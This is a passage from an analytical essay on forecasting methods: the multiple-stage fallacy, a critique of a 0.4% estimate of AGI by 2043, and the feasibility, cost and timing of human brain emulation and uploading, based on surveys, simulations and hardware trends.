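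Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, suggest a way to catch such an error without waiting for the result. Seventeen candidates were running, and each needed to attract attention, withstand scrutiny, win delegates and so on to become the nominee. If each had an even chance at each of the six steps, their probabilities of winning would add up to only 27%, though somebody was almost certain to be the nominee. Silver could have replied that some of the steps were harder for Trump, but he would then have had to explain why the other candidates had better chances when Trump was ahead in the polls.

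Technology forecasts lack this check, because no rule requires one of seventeen technologies to succeed. A forecaster can run a similar check by listing the necessary steps for a technology that already exists, as they would have looked fifty years before it arrived. If the method would have given smartphones a 0.1% chance, its 0.1% estimate for uploading is only weak evidence against uploading.

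### The charge against multiplying

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used Silver's estimate as an example of the multiple-stage fallacy. Jeff Kaufman quotes Yudkowsky's argument in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

Yudkowsky's main objection is that people multiply probabilities that aren't truly conditional. Under the chain rule, the probability for each stage should assume that every earlier stage has already succeeded. He suspects that Silver pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates, rather than a Trump who had just won several primaries. He adds that knowing the rule isn't enough, because people who imagine a surprising success change their minds much less than they would if they saw it happen.

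Yudkowsky also objects that people overlook other routes to the outcome, so some of the listed stages aren't necessary. He didn't think this had mattered much in Silver's case.

His last objection is that people tend to avoid probabilities near 0 or 100%, so a long enough list will make anything look improbable. A sceptic who wants a low answer therefore has a reason to keep adding stages. Suppose a step in an uploading forecast has an 80% chance, and somebody splits it into four equally difficult steps. Each now needs a conditional probability of about 95% to keep their combined probability at 80%. A cautious person who gives each one 80% cuts the combined probability to 41% without learning anything new about uploading.

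Readers who know the psychology of judgement may be especially easy to mislead. *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that an overall chance of 75% with two stages left requires estimates like 80% and 90% for those stages. Such estimates sound overconfident to anyone who has read that people are right less often than they expect. These readers have usually heard of the conjunction fallacy too, and may take a low product as a sign of careful thought. Yudkowsky concluded that people should give up the method altogether.

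### What the critics of the method get wrong

Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's list of everything that would have to go right for cryonics to work. The list is close to a forecast of uploading, because the main route Kaufman had in mind was scanning his frozen brain and running it as a simulation.

Kaufman replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps going well, and had said so in a footnote. For example, he had thought it fairly unlikely that running his simulation would cost too much, because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap and powerful computers. He had also considered other routes, such as doctors reviving the body itself, but he gave this less than 0.1% because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are so toxic. He wasn't looking for a low answer, since he wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability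 would make him sign up.

He conceded part of the last objection. An early version of his list had so many entries for miscellaneous problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure for "other reasons". He later fixed this, but the mistake shows how a list written in good faith can mislead in the way Yudkowsky feared. He also agreed that imagining several successes in a row is hard, and took this as a reason to put less weight on the result.

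Kaufman thinks that writing out the steps is still better than guessing the overall probability directly, partly because it makes the forecaster notice things that could go wrong. He compares it to the way companies estimate how many people will complete a process, by multiplying the fraction expected to get through each step, and says this works fairly well. But the comparison makes technology forecasts look more reliable than they are, because a company can count how many people drop out at each step and correct its figures, while forecasters have no record of how often the ability to scan a brain leads to emulating one.

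Still, it is easy to overstate the case against multiplying probabilities. By the chain rule, if the event happens exactly when all the steps do, and each conditional probability is right, then the product is right too. Anyone who accuses a forecast of the multiple-stage fallacy should therefore be able to say which probability is too low or which step is optional. Pointing out that the list is long isn't enough, because each added step is a chance to overestimate as well as to underestimate.

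Missing routes are often the easier problem to fix, because a forecaster can word the steps more broadly. For example, replacing "someone slices and scans a preserved brain" with "someone obtains enough data about one brain" covers almost every other way of getting the data.

Estimating the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded is hard, because a person's guesses about different steps often come from the same general attitude, such as a belief that big scientific projects usually disappoint. If three steps succeed against expectations, that is evidence against the attitude, and the estimates based on it for the other steps deserve less trust. This is difficult to allow for in advance, since a pessimist can imagine having a perfect brain scan and still judge the next step with the same pessimism.

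Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps can also give too low a figure when forecasters disagree. Suppose an optimist gives each of five steps an 80% chance, a pessimist gives each 20%, and an outsider thinks the two are equally likely to be right. The outsider would give each step 50% on its own, and multiplying the five together gives 3%. But each success would be a reason to trust the optimist more about the remaining steps, even if the outsider had no idea why the optimist had been right. Allowing for this raises the chance of all five succeeding to 16%.

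### Too many routes

A forecaster who wants a high answer can make the opposite mistake by listing many routes to an event and giving each a little too much probability. Suppose an enthusiast gives each of ten independent routes to uploading a modest-sounding 10%. The chance that at least one works is then 65%. If the right figure for each is 2%, the chance is only 18%. It is hard to choose between 2% and 10% for a technique nobody has tried, just as it was hard to choose between 50% and 69% for Trump's stages.

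People seldom write this calculation out. They say it could happen in many ways and leave the audience to infer that the total probability is high. Bar-Hillel's results suggest that this argument is sometimes a useful correction, because people underestimate the probability of events that can happen in many ways. The argument becomes an error when the routes overlap or when some were added only to lengthen the list.

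Kaufman gives a simple example of inconsistent estimates for different routes to the same outcome. Someone might put the chance of war at 50% and, when asked separately, also give 50% to war with Russia and 50% to war with China. Those numbers are consistent only if the two wars are certain to happen together or not at all. Otherwise, the chance of war must be higher than 50%, or at least one of the other numbers must be lower.

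The two errors are closely related, since a list of steps that must all succeed is also a list of ways to fail. A sceptic who gives each of ten steps too low a chance of success also gives each of ten possible failures too high a chance. In the usual version of the multiple-stage fallacy, a sceptic lists too many routes to failure. It therefore helps to estimate the chance of failure as well as the chance of success. Someone who gives each of ten independent steps an 80% chance of success should check whether they also believe there is an 89% chance that at least one will fail.

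### The 0.4% estimate under both charges

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their paper for a contest whose judges gave probabilities of about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043. The contest set the requirement that AI do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. The paper's limit of $25 an hour includes a share of training costs and, where a task needs one, a robot body. An AI as intelligent as any human would not count as AGI if it were too expensive for ordinary work, and neither would vehicles that made every human driver unnecessary.

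Here are all ten of their estimates for 2043, with the product after each step.

| Step | Estimate | Product so far | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms | 60% | 60% | Nobody knows how yet, but progress is promising |
| Learning faster than humans | 40% | 24% | Many skills take people years of practice and feedback |
| Running cost below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% | Hardware is much less efficient than brains, and AGI's needs are very uncertain |
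| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% | Basic tasks remain unsolved, but the trend is good |
| Far more chips and power | 46% | 1.1% | AGI might need 100,000 silicon wafers or a billion |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.7% | Governments will react to lost jobs and security fears |
| No delay caused by AI | 90% | 0.7% | Advanced AI may itself advise slowing down |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.5% | China may invade Taiwan, or a rival may lash out |
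| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.4% | Engineered diseases become easier to make |
| No derailment by depression | 95% | 0.4% | One per 200 years, with half of them causing enough delay |

The paper avoids the conjunction fallacy because it multiplies the probabilities of all its steps. The multiple-stage fallacy is a more serious objection, and the paper anticipates two parts of it.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answer the objection that their list misses possible routes to AGI by saying that its steps are general and don't assume any particular design. The only firm technical assumption they admit to is that AGI by 2043 would almost certainly run on transistors made in expensive factories, which seems safe over twenty years. AI might transform the world through software alone, long before anyone builds a good cheap robot, but that is not the event they are forecasting. The contest invited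 entries about related ideas such as "transformative AI", and this paper chose a demanding definition of AGI, so much of its disagreement with less sceptical forecasts may be about what "AGI" means.

The paper replies that some of its conditional probabilities are quite different from the unconditional ones. It predicts that a world on the way to AGI would have faster construction, better chips and less danger from natural pandemics, but more danger from regulation, war and engineered diseases. These adjustments go in reasonable directions, but it is harder to tell whether they are large enough. If AGI came to cost less than $25 an hour, the most likely explanation would be that it needs far less computation than a brain does, because the paper predicts that hardware will stay far less efficient than the brain. AGI would then also need fewer chips, and the paper itself says that manufacturing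 would be easy if the need were small. Success at the cost step should therefore raise the estimate for chips and power a good deal. That estimate, 46%, already allows for faster construction, but it may still be too low.

The order of the table is also a problem. If cheap AGI, good robots and enough chips all exist by 2043, it is hard to see how a war could have prevented them from existing by then. Read literally, the last five estimates should therefore be close to 100%. They make more sense if the first five describe what would happen without a derailment. A footnote in the paper partly supports this reading, suggesting that it might be more natural to estimate chip production on the assumption that nothing has derailed it. The choice hardly affects the answer, which is about 1% on the literal reading and 0.4% on the other.

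The paper discusses the tendency to choose middling numbers in less detail. Its summary explains both the 60% for algorithms and the 40% for faster learning with the words "Hard to say", and people tend to pick a number near the middle when they are unsure. The other estimates have better support. The 16% comes from combining two probability distributions, and the 95% from a rough historical frequency.

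Splitting the steps also doesn't seem to have lowered the paper's estimate much. An outline near the beginning has only seven steps, one of which combines regulation and AI-caused delay, and another war, pandemics and depression. The table's numbers multiply to 63% for the first group and 60% for the second, and many people would probably have given similar estimates without the split.

Together, the five derailment estimates leave a 38% chance that nothing derails AGI. A judge who gave AGI by 2043 a 45% chance must therefore disagree with at least one of them, even if every technical step is certain to succeed. If a 62% chance of derailment seems too high to someone, either one of the estimates is too pessimistic or that person is underestimating the likelihood of an event that could happen in five ways.

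Allyn-Feuer and Sanders claim that their conclusion holds under any reasonable disagreement about the individual numbers, and that readers will find it hard to get above 10%. But halving every chance of failure in the table, so that a 60% chance of success becomes 80% and a 16% chance becomes 58%, raises the product to 12%, which is thirty times their answer and inside the judges' range. A reader who is consistently half as doubtful as they are isn't obviously unreasonable.

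They also advise forecasters to avoid extreme confidence unless they have a very good argument, such as a law of physics. Yet their own estimate of 0.4% implies 99.6% confidence that the event won't happen. They defend this by saying that the event is very demanding and the date is near. They think the same event is rather likely by 2100, and Sanders was working at OpenAI, a company trying to build AGI, when they wrote the paper. So they don't fit Yudkowsky's picture of sceptics who add stages because they want a low answer.

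The paper has a point about near dates. It lists 31 predictions of when self-driving cars would arrive, made between 1940 and 2023, and rates 27 of them as too optimistic. The other four could not yet be judged when the paper appeared.

The forecast will not resolve until January 2043, but the evidence from 2025 and 2026 on what AI software can do already bears on some of its steps, most directly algorithms and learning. Even if that evidence made both steps certain, the total would rise only to 1.7% with the other eight numbers unchanged. Granting the $25 step as well takes it to about 10%, so the price of an hour's human work from an AI system is more informative than another impressive result achieved regardless of cost. Evidence about robots in ordinary workplaces, construction of chip factories and power stations, new laws and the risk of war bears on the remaining steps. The other eight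 numbers should change too, however. If the software succeeds much sooner than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected, that is also some evidence that they overestimated how much computation AGI needs, and a reason to re-examine their estimates for cost, chips and robots.

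## Scanning and modelling a human brain

Nearly every route to uploading depends on three scientific premises. A computer must be able to do what a brain does, a scan must capture whatever makes a particular brain work as it does, and researchers must be able to turn that scan into a working model. These premises mostly affect p, the chance that uploading ever happens, rather than when it would happen. People who publish a date for uploading usually take them for granted.

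### Can a computer do what a brain does?

Neuroscientists already describe single neurons with equations, some of which model the ion channels that open and close as a neuron fires. A large enough computer could solve these equations for every neuron in a brain at once. The main objection is that the equations may leave out something essential, either a physical process that no digital computer can reproduce or some property of living tissue that experience depends on.

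Quantum effects are the usual candidate for the uncomputable process, but few neuroscientists seem to think they matter for memory. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) asked 312 neuroscientists what information, beyond a static snapshot of a brain, somebody might need to read a memory from it. Only 5.2% chose quantum-level properties.

The point about experience is harder to settle. One common reply is to imagine surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job. The person would behave the same throughout, so if experience needed living tissue, it would have to fade or vanish while the person kept insisting nothing had changed. Many philosophers find that implausible. But the argument works only if artificial parts can do a neuron's job, so it can't be used against someone who thinks the brain does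 something uncomputable.

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 researchers and forecasters how likely it was that a brain simulation could, in principle, have subjective experiences. The median answer was 88%, but they recruited many respondents from groups that study digital minds and warn that believers are probably overrepresented. They also cite a 2020 survey in which 36% of philosophers of mind, more than for any other position, accepted or leaned towards functionalism, the view that experience depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. Like the dispute over personal identity, the question of whether a simulation could have experiences matters only to forecasters who promise that people will live on as uploads.

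### What the scan must capture

The best evidence that a scan could capture a person's memories comes from surgery. Surgeons sometimes cool patients so deeply that the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients keep their long-term memories. In animals, drugs that block protein production disrupt a memory if researchers give them around the time of training, but not if they give them six or more days later. Long-term memories therefore seem to be stored in something stable, which a scanner might be able to record from a dead brain.

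The objection is that nobody knows which of the brain's stable features matter. In the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and in the strength of those connections. Yet most respondents thought that reading a memory would require knowing the types and locations of at least some individual molecules. Forty-six percent agreed, and 32% disagreed, that someone could in theory read a specific memory from a static snapshot that included the molecules. Nearly half thought that recordings of changing brain activity might also be necessary.

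Scans can record more about the brain's molecules than they do now. Most wiring maps come from electron microscopes, which show the shapes of cells but very little about which molecules they contain. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak the tissue in a polymer that swells, which can enlarge the tissue up to twenty times. They can then label individual proteins with fluorescent dyes and image the tissue with an ordinary light microscope. If a model turns out to need hundreds of kinds of molecules, scanning will become slower and more expensive, but probably not impossible.

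Some people think a brain scan must come with recordings of the brain's activity, and a better scanner would not resolve their objection. The surgical evidence suggests they are wrong about where memories are stored. But they may be right that a working model needs recordings, because a snapshot doesn't show how each cell behaves.

### From a wiring map to a working model

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as the original, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer very well, but when asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. An emulation would either remember the event or report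 that it couldn't.

A wiring map is only part of what an emulation needs. Even a simple digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of adjustable numbers, such as how strongly each synapse acts and how quickly the cell recovers after firing. Researchers set these numbers by comparing the model with recordings from living neurons, but these recordings are scarce. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while telling individual cells apart.

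The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and scientists published its wiring map in 1986, but there is still no emulation of it, a failure sceptics often cite. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, blames the shortage of recordings in a 2026 essay (Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*). Small animals aren't always easier to measure than large ones. A crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice the head's width every second and twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow, so the best recordings cover about half the neurons in a worm held still and less than a third in one that moves freely.

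That is a fair explanation of the worm's slow progress, but it gives little reason for optimism about human brains. Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-cell recording across a whole mammalian brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They propose instead to collect complete maps and recordings from small animals, learn from them how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, and apply what they learn to larger brains for which only the map exists. Schons calls this approach speculative and "surprisingly underexplored". A forecast of uploading from preserved brains depends heavily on it, since nobody can record activity in a dead brain.

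Here is how far the work has come in the five species that Zanichelli and colleagues cover.

| | Neurons | Wiring map | Recordings of single cells | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | About ten complete | About half the neurons | Reproduce basic behaviours in a virtual body |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Tens of thousands of neurons | Predict activity behind feeding and grooming |
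| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Scanned, still being checked in 2025 | About 80% of the brain, too slowly to catch every spike | Reproduce some eye movements and swimming responses |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | About 1% of neurons | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³, less than a millionth of the brain | Tiny areas, in patients | Human-sized networks with mostly guessed wiring |

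None of these models is a validated emulation. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran the largest human one, with 86 billion digital neurons, on 14,000 graphics processors. It simulated about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of normal speed. The researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell, and gave each neuron a fraction of the usual number of synapses. The run was a good test of the computers but provided little evidence about whether anyone can emulate a brain.

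### The fly that nobody uploaded

In March 2026 the head of the start-up Eon Systems announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." A video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming and eating next to a flickering picture of its brain. If the claim had been true, all three premises would have held for an insect.

Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a blog post from the same month, explains that the company had connected an existing model of the fly's brain, based on the complete wiring map, to an existing virtual body. When the virtual fly touched sugar or collected dust, the program activated the matching sensory neurons. The brain model then ran for 15 milliseconds, and the program read the activity of a few hand-picked neurons as commands such as "walk forward" or "groom". Controllers already able to make the body walk and groom then carried out these commands. In a living fly,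 about 15,000 neurons in the equivalent of a spinal cord turn such commands into leg movements, and the demonstration included none of them.

The blog's most damaging point is that a short script (groom if dusty, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could have replaced the brain model and produced much the same video. Nobody could tell from the fly's behaviour whether the brain model was doing something realistic. Eon Systems' own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest than the announcement and calls the fly "very much a work-in-progress".

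The episode also showed that the field has no agreed test of success. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, responded by calling for standard success criteria, as Zanichelli and colleagues had done the year before. They want tests that go beyond predicting activity, including tests of how a model responds when researchers interfere with particular neurons. Until such tests exist, people could disagree about whether a forecast that "a fly brain will be emulated by 2035" had come true.

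### What a human brain might cost

Wiring maps have progressed much faster than recordings. The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Much of the work is proofreading, in which people correct the software's mistakes in tracing neurons. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that proofreading a mouse's brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks a complete mouse map could be made in about five years for $100 million, using expansion microscopy, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and a tracing program from Google that cuts proofreading by a factor of about 80.

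A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's. Schons multiplies the cost of a mouse map by 1,000 and gets about $100 billion for the first human map. Later in the essay, he optimistically estimates that the first human emulation will cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s. An emulation needs a map, so the second estimate can hold only if mapping costs much less than $100 billion. He says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years, and that all of this depends on first succeeding with a small animal.

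His date is for the first human emulations, which he expects to be generic because researchers will have to combine data from many brains to fill the gaps. Uploading, which means copying a particular person with that person's memories, is a further step, and he gives no date for it.

### Sandberg's simulation

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) simulated the development of brain emulation many times to estimate when it would arrive. He assumed that emulation requires enough computing power, a project with the money to buy it, a technology that can scan one human brain in enough detail, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a model that runs.

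1. The program picks a level of detail at random, from a scale that runs from coarse models down to individual molecules and beyond. The average is a detailed model of the electrical behaviour of neurons, and the spread is about one level either way. The level determines how much computing power the emulation needs.
2. It picks a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
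3. It draws a future for the price of computing by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random resample of historical data. Hardware is ready when the budget can buy the power needed, which in some runs never happens.
4. It picks a year within the next 30 in which serious work on scanning whole brains begins.
5. Scanning succeeds some years after that. Sandberg used a normal distribution with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10, and made any negative delays positive.
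6. Neuroscience starts in the same year as scanning but has a standard deviation of 30 years, because he considered it the hardest part to estimate.
7. Emulation arrives when the last of hardware, scanning and neuroscience is ready.

Sandberg ran the model 100,000 times. In 20% of the runs, computers never became powerful enough. Among the rest, the median arrival date for brain emulation was 2064, with a quarter of runs reaching it by 2053 and three quarters by 2080. Only 2.4% reached it before 2040. Hardware was the last to be ready in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

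He then repeated the exercise with a different set of data on computing, collected by the economist William Nordhaus.

| | Main data | Nordhaus data |
|---|---|---|
| Never arrives | 20% | 51% |
| Median date, if it arrives | 2064 | 2059 |
| Middle half of dates, if it arrives | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 |
| Chance of arrival by 2040 | 2% | 5% |
| Chance of arrival by the median date | 40% by 2064 | 25% by 2059 |

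The last two rows include the runs in which emulation never arrives. For example, half of the successful 80% is 40% of all runs, and half of the successful 49% is about 25%. The Nordhaus data make emulation less likely overall, even though their median date among successful runs is five years earlier. By 2059, they give a chance of about 25%, compared with roughly 31% for the main data. The chance reaches one half in about 2072 with the main data, but never does with the Nordhaus data because only 49% of those runs succeed.

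The median moved earlier largely because the difficult cases dropped out. Suppose five runs arrive in 2045, 2055, 2065, 2080 and 2100, so that the median is 2065. Now suppose computing levels off sooner, and the two slowest runs never arrive. The median of the remaining three is 2055. It has moved ten years earlier although no run got any faster. Something else contributed in Sandberg's case, because the chance of arrival by 2040 really did rise, from 2% to 5%. The Nordhaus data made hardware somewhat better in the near term and much worse in the long term. (When Sandberg let computing grow for ever, but more slowly, the median moved to 2115.)

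The simulation also suggests that the time between the first emulation and a large number of them might depend on which technology arrives last. If hardware arrives last, the first emulation uses up the whole budget, and researchers may have been able to emulate small animals for a long time before they could afford to emulate a person. If neuroscience arrives last, computers may have been powerful enough for decades, so somebody could run thousands of copies soon after the first success, with much less warning. Some of Sandberg's runs produced billions of emulations for $1 million, but he was unsure how seriously to take those results.

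### How much of the date is guesswork

Sandberg acknowledges that his model mostly combines his own guesses. Only the computing curves come from data. He chose the range of budgets, the 30-year window for starting and both delays, and he based the level of detail on the consensus of a workshop. He doubts that anyone can estimate the neuroscience delay, because researchers will only learn what kind of problem they face once they have largely solved it. Running the model 100,000 times removes noise from the calculation but doesn't make his guesses more accurate.

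The model's biggest omission is the possibility that one of its scientific premises is false. Sandberg assumes there is some way to turn a scan into a working emulation, and says the chance of this can't be estimated. He is right that this chance doesn't affect the date if emulation is feasible, but it greatly affects the probability of an emulation by any given date. Someone who gives the premises a 60% chance of all being true should cut the 40% chance of an emulation by 2064 to 24%. The model also leaves out wars, bans, the cost of scanning, the cost of energy, the chance that better scans would speed up neuroscience, and the option of running an emulation slowly on a weaker computer.

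Evidence since 2014 suggests that he may have been too optimistic about scanning. It was the last requirement to be met in only 8% of his simulation runs, but he did not include its cost. Schons's figure of $100 billion for a first map of a human brain is a hundred times the largest computing budget in the simulation. Twelve years of the 30-year window have passed, and the big American programme that Schons describes aims to scan only about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, so the runs in which work on whole human brains began early now look wrong.

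Hardware may be less of an obstacle than he thought. Schons estimates that a human-sized model made of the simplest digital neurons would need about 20,000 graphics processors today, though it would run slowly because moving data between the processors takes so long. Nobody knows whether neurons that simple are good enough, but if they are, computing power would almost certainly not be the last requirement to be met.

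### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked their 312 neuroscientists for dates. Between August and October 2024, they invited specialists in how the brain stores memories, and 33 of the 273 with working email addresses responded (12.1%). Over the same period, they invited 3,830 people listed in the programmes of a computational neuroscience conference, and 279 responded (7.3%). About three quarters of those who started the survey finished it.

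With response rates this low, respondents may not be typical. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for uploading had no special reason to respond, and the researchers paid $20 or $75 to people who finished. But conferences on computational neuroscience probably attract people who think computers can model brains. The lead author has written a book subtitled *How and Why We Should Abolish Death*.

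Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one human brain. The medians were 2075, 2125 and 2200. The median 50% year was 2065 for a mouse and 2045 for the worm. Respondents had to choose the nearest year from a list that went up in tens from 2025 to 2095 and then offered only 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never". Someone whose answer was 2110 had to pick a year 15 years away, and someone whose 90% year was 2400 had to choose between 2200 and "Never". The survey is not much use for judging a claim about "a few centuries", because the list stops before most of that period.

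The paper doesn't give the overall share of respondents who answered "Never", but it reports that 10.3% saw less than a 10% chance of anyone ever emulating a human brain. Presumably, they chose "Never" even for their 10% year. Others could have chosen "Never" only for the 50% or 90% year.

The dates are hard to reconcile with the same respondents' doubts about feasibility. They gave a median probability of 40% that someone could, even in theory, emulate an animal from its preserved brain and general knowledge of how its species' neurons behave. The median rose to 62% if detailed recordings from the same animal's brain cells were also available. Yet the median year by which respondents were 90% confident of a human emulation was 2200. If they counted "Never" as later than every year, at least half of them were 90% confident that it would happen by then.

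Some of this could come from comparing medians, since the half of respondents who were confident about 2200 needn't be the half who doubted feasibility. Opinion did seem to be split. On a related question, whether a preserved brain would contain enough information to decode at least some memories, answers clustered around 10% and 75%, and few people held a view near the median of 41%. Some respondents may also have been thinking of routes that don't involve preserved brains. But the 62% figure is for a complete map plus detailed recordings, and it is difficult to think of a route that would supply much more information.

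I suspect many respondents answered the question about dates as if it began "if it ever happens", even though they could choose "Never". In that case, 2125 is the median for G rather than F. The chance of a human emulation by 2125 would then be about 31% if p is 62%, which is a generous figure, and 20% if p is 40%. These numbers are rough, but they fit the rest of the survey better than an even chance does.

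Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019), a question on a public forecasting website, had a median answer of November 2073 from 173 forecasters in October 2025. That is close to Sandberg's date and half a century before the neuroscientists'. The range shown with the median ran from 2042 to 2207, so these forecasters are very uncertain too.

### Will AI speed all this up?

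People usually respond to forecasts of slow progress by saying that artificial intelligence will soon do the research. AI programs already do one part of it, tracing neurons through stacks of images with far fewer errors than earlier software. That improvement is a large part of why Schons stopped thinking of brain emulation as absurd. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents also expected AI to make emulation arrive sooner.

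Schons doubts that such gains will multiply across the whole process. Many steps have to happen in sequence, and chemistry and physics determine how long they take. Researchers have to fix the tissue, expand it, stain it and image it, and keep animals alive while recording from them. Suppose a programme would take 40 years, 30 of them spent on analysis and 10 on laboratory work that can't be hurried. If AI makes the analysis ten times faster, the programme takes 13 years. If AI makes it a thousand times faster, the programme still takes just over 10. But nobody knows how much laboratory work AI could make unnecessary. It might design better instruments, or work out how neurons behave from fewer experiments. The second would matter more, because the field is weakest at inferring function from structure.

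AI could also slow emulation by drawing funding away from it. Respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey pointed out that large brain-simulation projects such as Europe's Human Brain Project had fallen short of their goals, and that investors now prefer AI products they can sell. The respondents gave brain simulations an 88% chance of being conscious in principle, but a median of only 15% for being the *first* conscious computer system, compared with 50% for systems built by machine learning. These estimates provide little evidence about when emulation will arrive, since brain simulations could come second and still come soon. The answers also date from February and March 2025 and may be outdated, because AI changes quickly.

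The Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (will_aldred, 2024) stood at 1% in November 2025, with 76 forecasters. In December 2024 it had stood at 1.5%, with a spread from 0.1% to 30%. A similar Metaculus question, on whether radical life extension would be widely available five years after AGI, stood at 65%. Different people may have answered the two questions, but together the forecasts suggest that Metaculus users expect AGI to transform medicine quickly and still not deliver uploading within five years.

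One percent seems too low to me, given how little anyone knows about what AGI could do in a laboratory, but it covers only five years. If AGI arrived in 2035, the site's own median date for emulating a brain would still be 38 years away, which leaves plenty of time for AGI to speed up the work more gradually. For a claim about the next few centuries, it hardly matters whether AI saves 20 years or 50. AI would change such a forecast much more if it settled one of the premises, for instance by learning to predict from a scan how a mouse's neurons behave, or by showing that no scan contains enough information for that.

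## Extending hardware trends

In Sandberg's simulation, computing was most often the last requirement for an upload to arrive, and it has the longest statistical record of any of the requirements. Anyone who extends that record into the future assumes that it tracks the quantity an emulation needs, that improvement will continue at roughly the past rate, and that no limit will stop it before the forecast date. Data from many technologies show how reliable the assumption of a steady rate is over a decade or two, but they contain very little information about limits that computers haven't reached yet.

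### Density, dollars and joules

Moore's law is a forecast by Gordon Moore of Intel that the number of transistors (microscopic switches) on a chip would double every two years, or grow by about 41% a year. Smaller transistors also used to be faster and cheaper and to need less power, so people began to use "Moore's law" for almost any improvement in computers. Those improvements no longer happen together, so forecasters have to specify which one they mean.

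The slowdown is clearest in transistor density, the number of transistors in a given area. New manufacturing processes used to arrive about every two years. But Gwennap's *Fewer Find 3nm Worth the Wait* reported that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC expected to ship its 3 nm chips three years after its 5 nm ones, with a smaller gain in density than earlier processes had brought. Hutcheson, who had championed Moore's law for more than 40 years, declared it dead in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* (2025) because the cost of a given area of chip was rising faster than the number of transistors on it. After a chip conference at the end of 2025, Wong, Koch and Chiang wrote in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (2026) that progress in density, power use and cost had "slowed to a crawl".

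Transistor density currently has no agreed annual growth rate because manufacturers announce their gains one process at a time. TechInsights' *Moore's Law broken?* shows that if density grew by only 7% in two years, ordinary inflation of 4% a year would be enough to make each transistor more expensive.

Computation per dollar is still improving quickly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a research institute's set of charts, puts the gain for AI chips at 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. The cost of a calculation can fall even while the cost of a transistor rises, because designers keep finding better ways to use transistors. TSMC's *Moore's Law is not Dead*, a 2019 company post, attributes most performance gains since the 2000s to new chip designs and splitting work between many processors, rather than to faster switching. AI chips have also gained from arithmetic that uses fewer digits.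 Designers can't repeat that indefinitely, since after going from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit ones, they can halve the length only twice more. It also isn't clear that a model of a neuron would tolerate such coarse arithmetic.

Koomey's law is the observation that computation per joule doubles about every 1.57 years. According to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026), this trend is flattening as chips approach the lowest energy per operation that present technology allows. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports that the most efficient supercomputer did 4.5 billion calculations per joule in late 2013 and 65 billion in 2023, with no significant improvement in the latest rankings. AI chips have done somewhat better, with the leading ones becoming 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes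 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman also measured performance per chip, regardless of price or power use.

| | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, as originally meant | 41% | 2 years |
| Koomey's law | 56% | 1.6 years |
| Computation per dollar, AI chips since 2023 | 49% | 1.7 years |
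| Computation per joule, leading AI chips | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Computation per joule, best supercomputer, 2013–2023 | 31% | 2.6 years |
| Computation per AI chip | 36% | 2.3 years |

Small differences between these rates produce large differences in the result over time. In twenty years, growth of 49% a year multiplies a quantity by about 2,900, while growth of 31% multiplies it by about 220.

The 49% figure also needs care. Epoch AI divides the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by the money spent on them, so the result jumps when buyers switch to a new generation. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) warns that its chart, based on similar data, shows theoretical peak performance and leaves out electricity, cooling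 and buildings, all of which a project to run somebody's mind for decades would have to pay for.

### Forecasting with the future hidden

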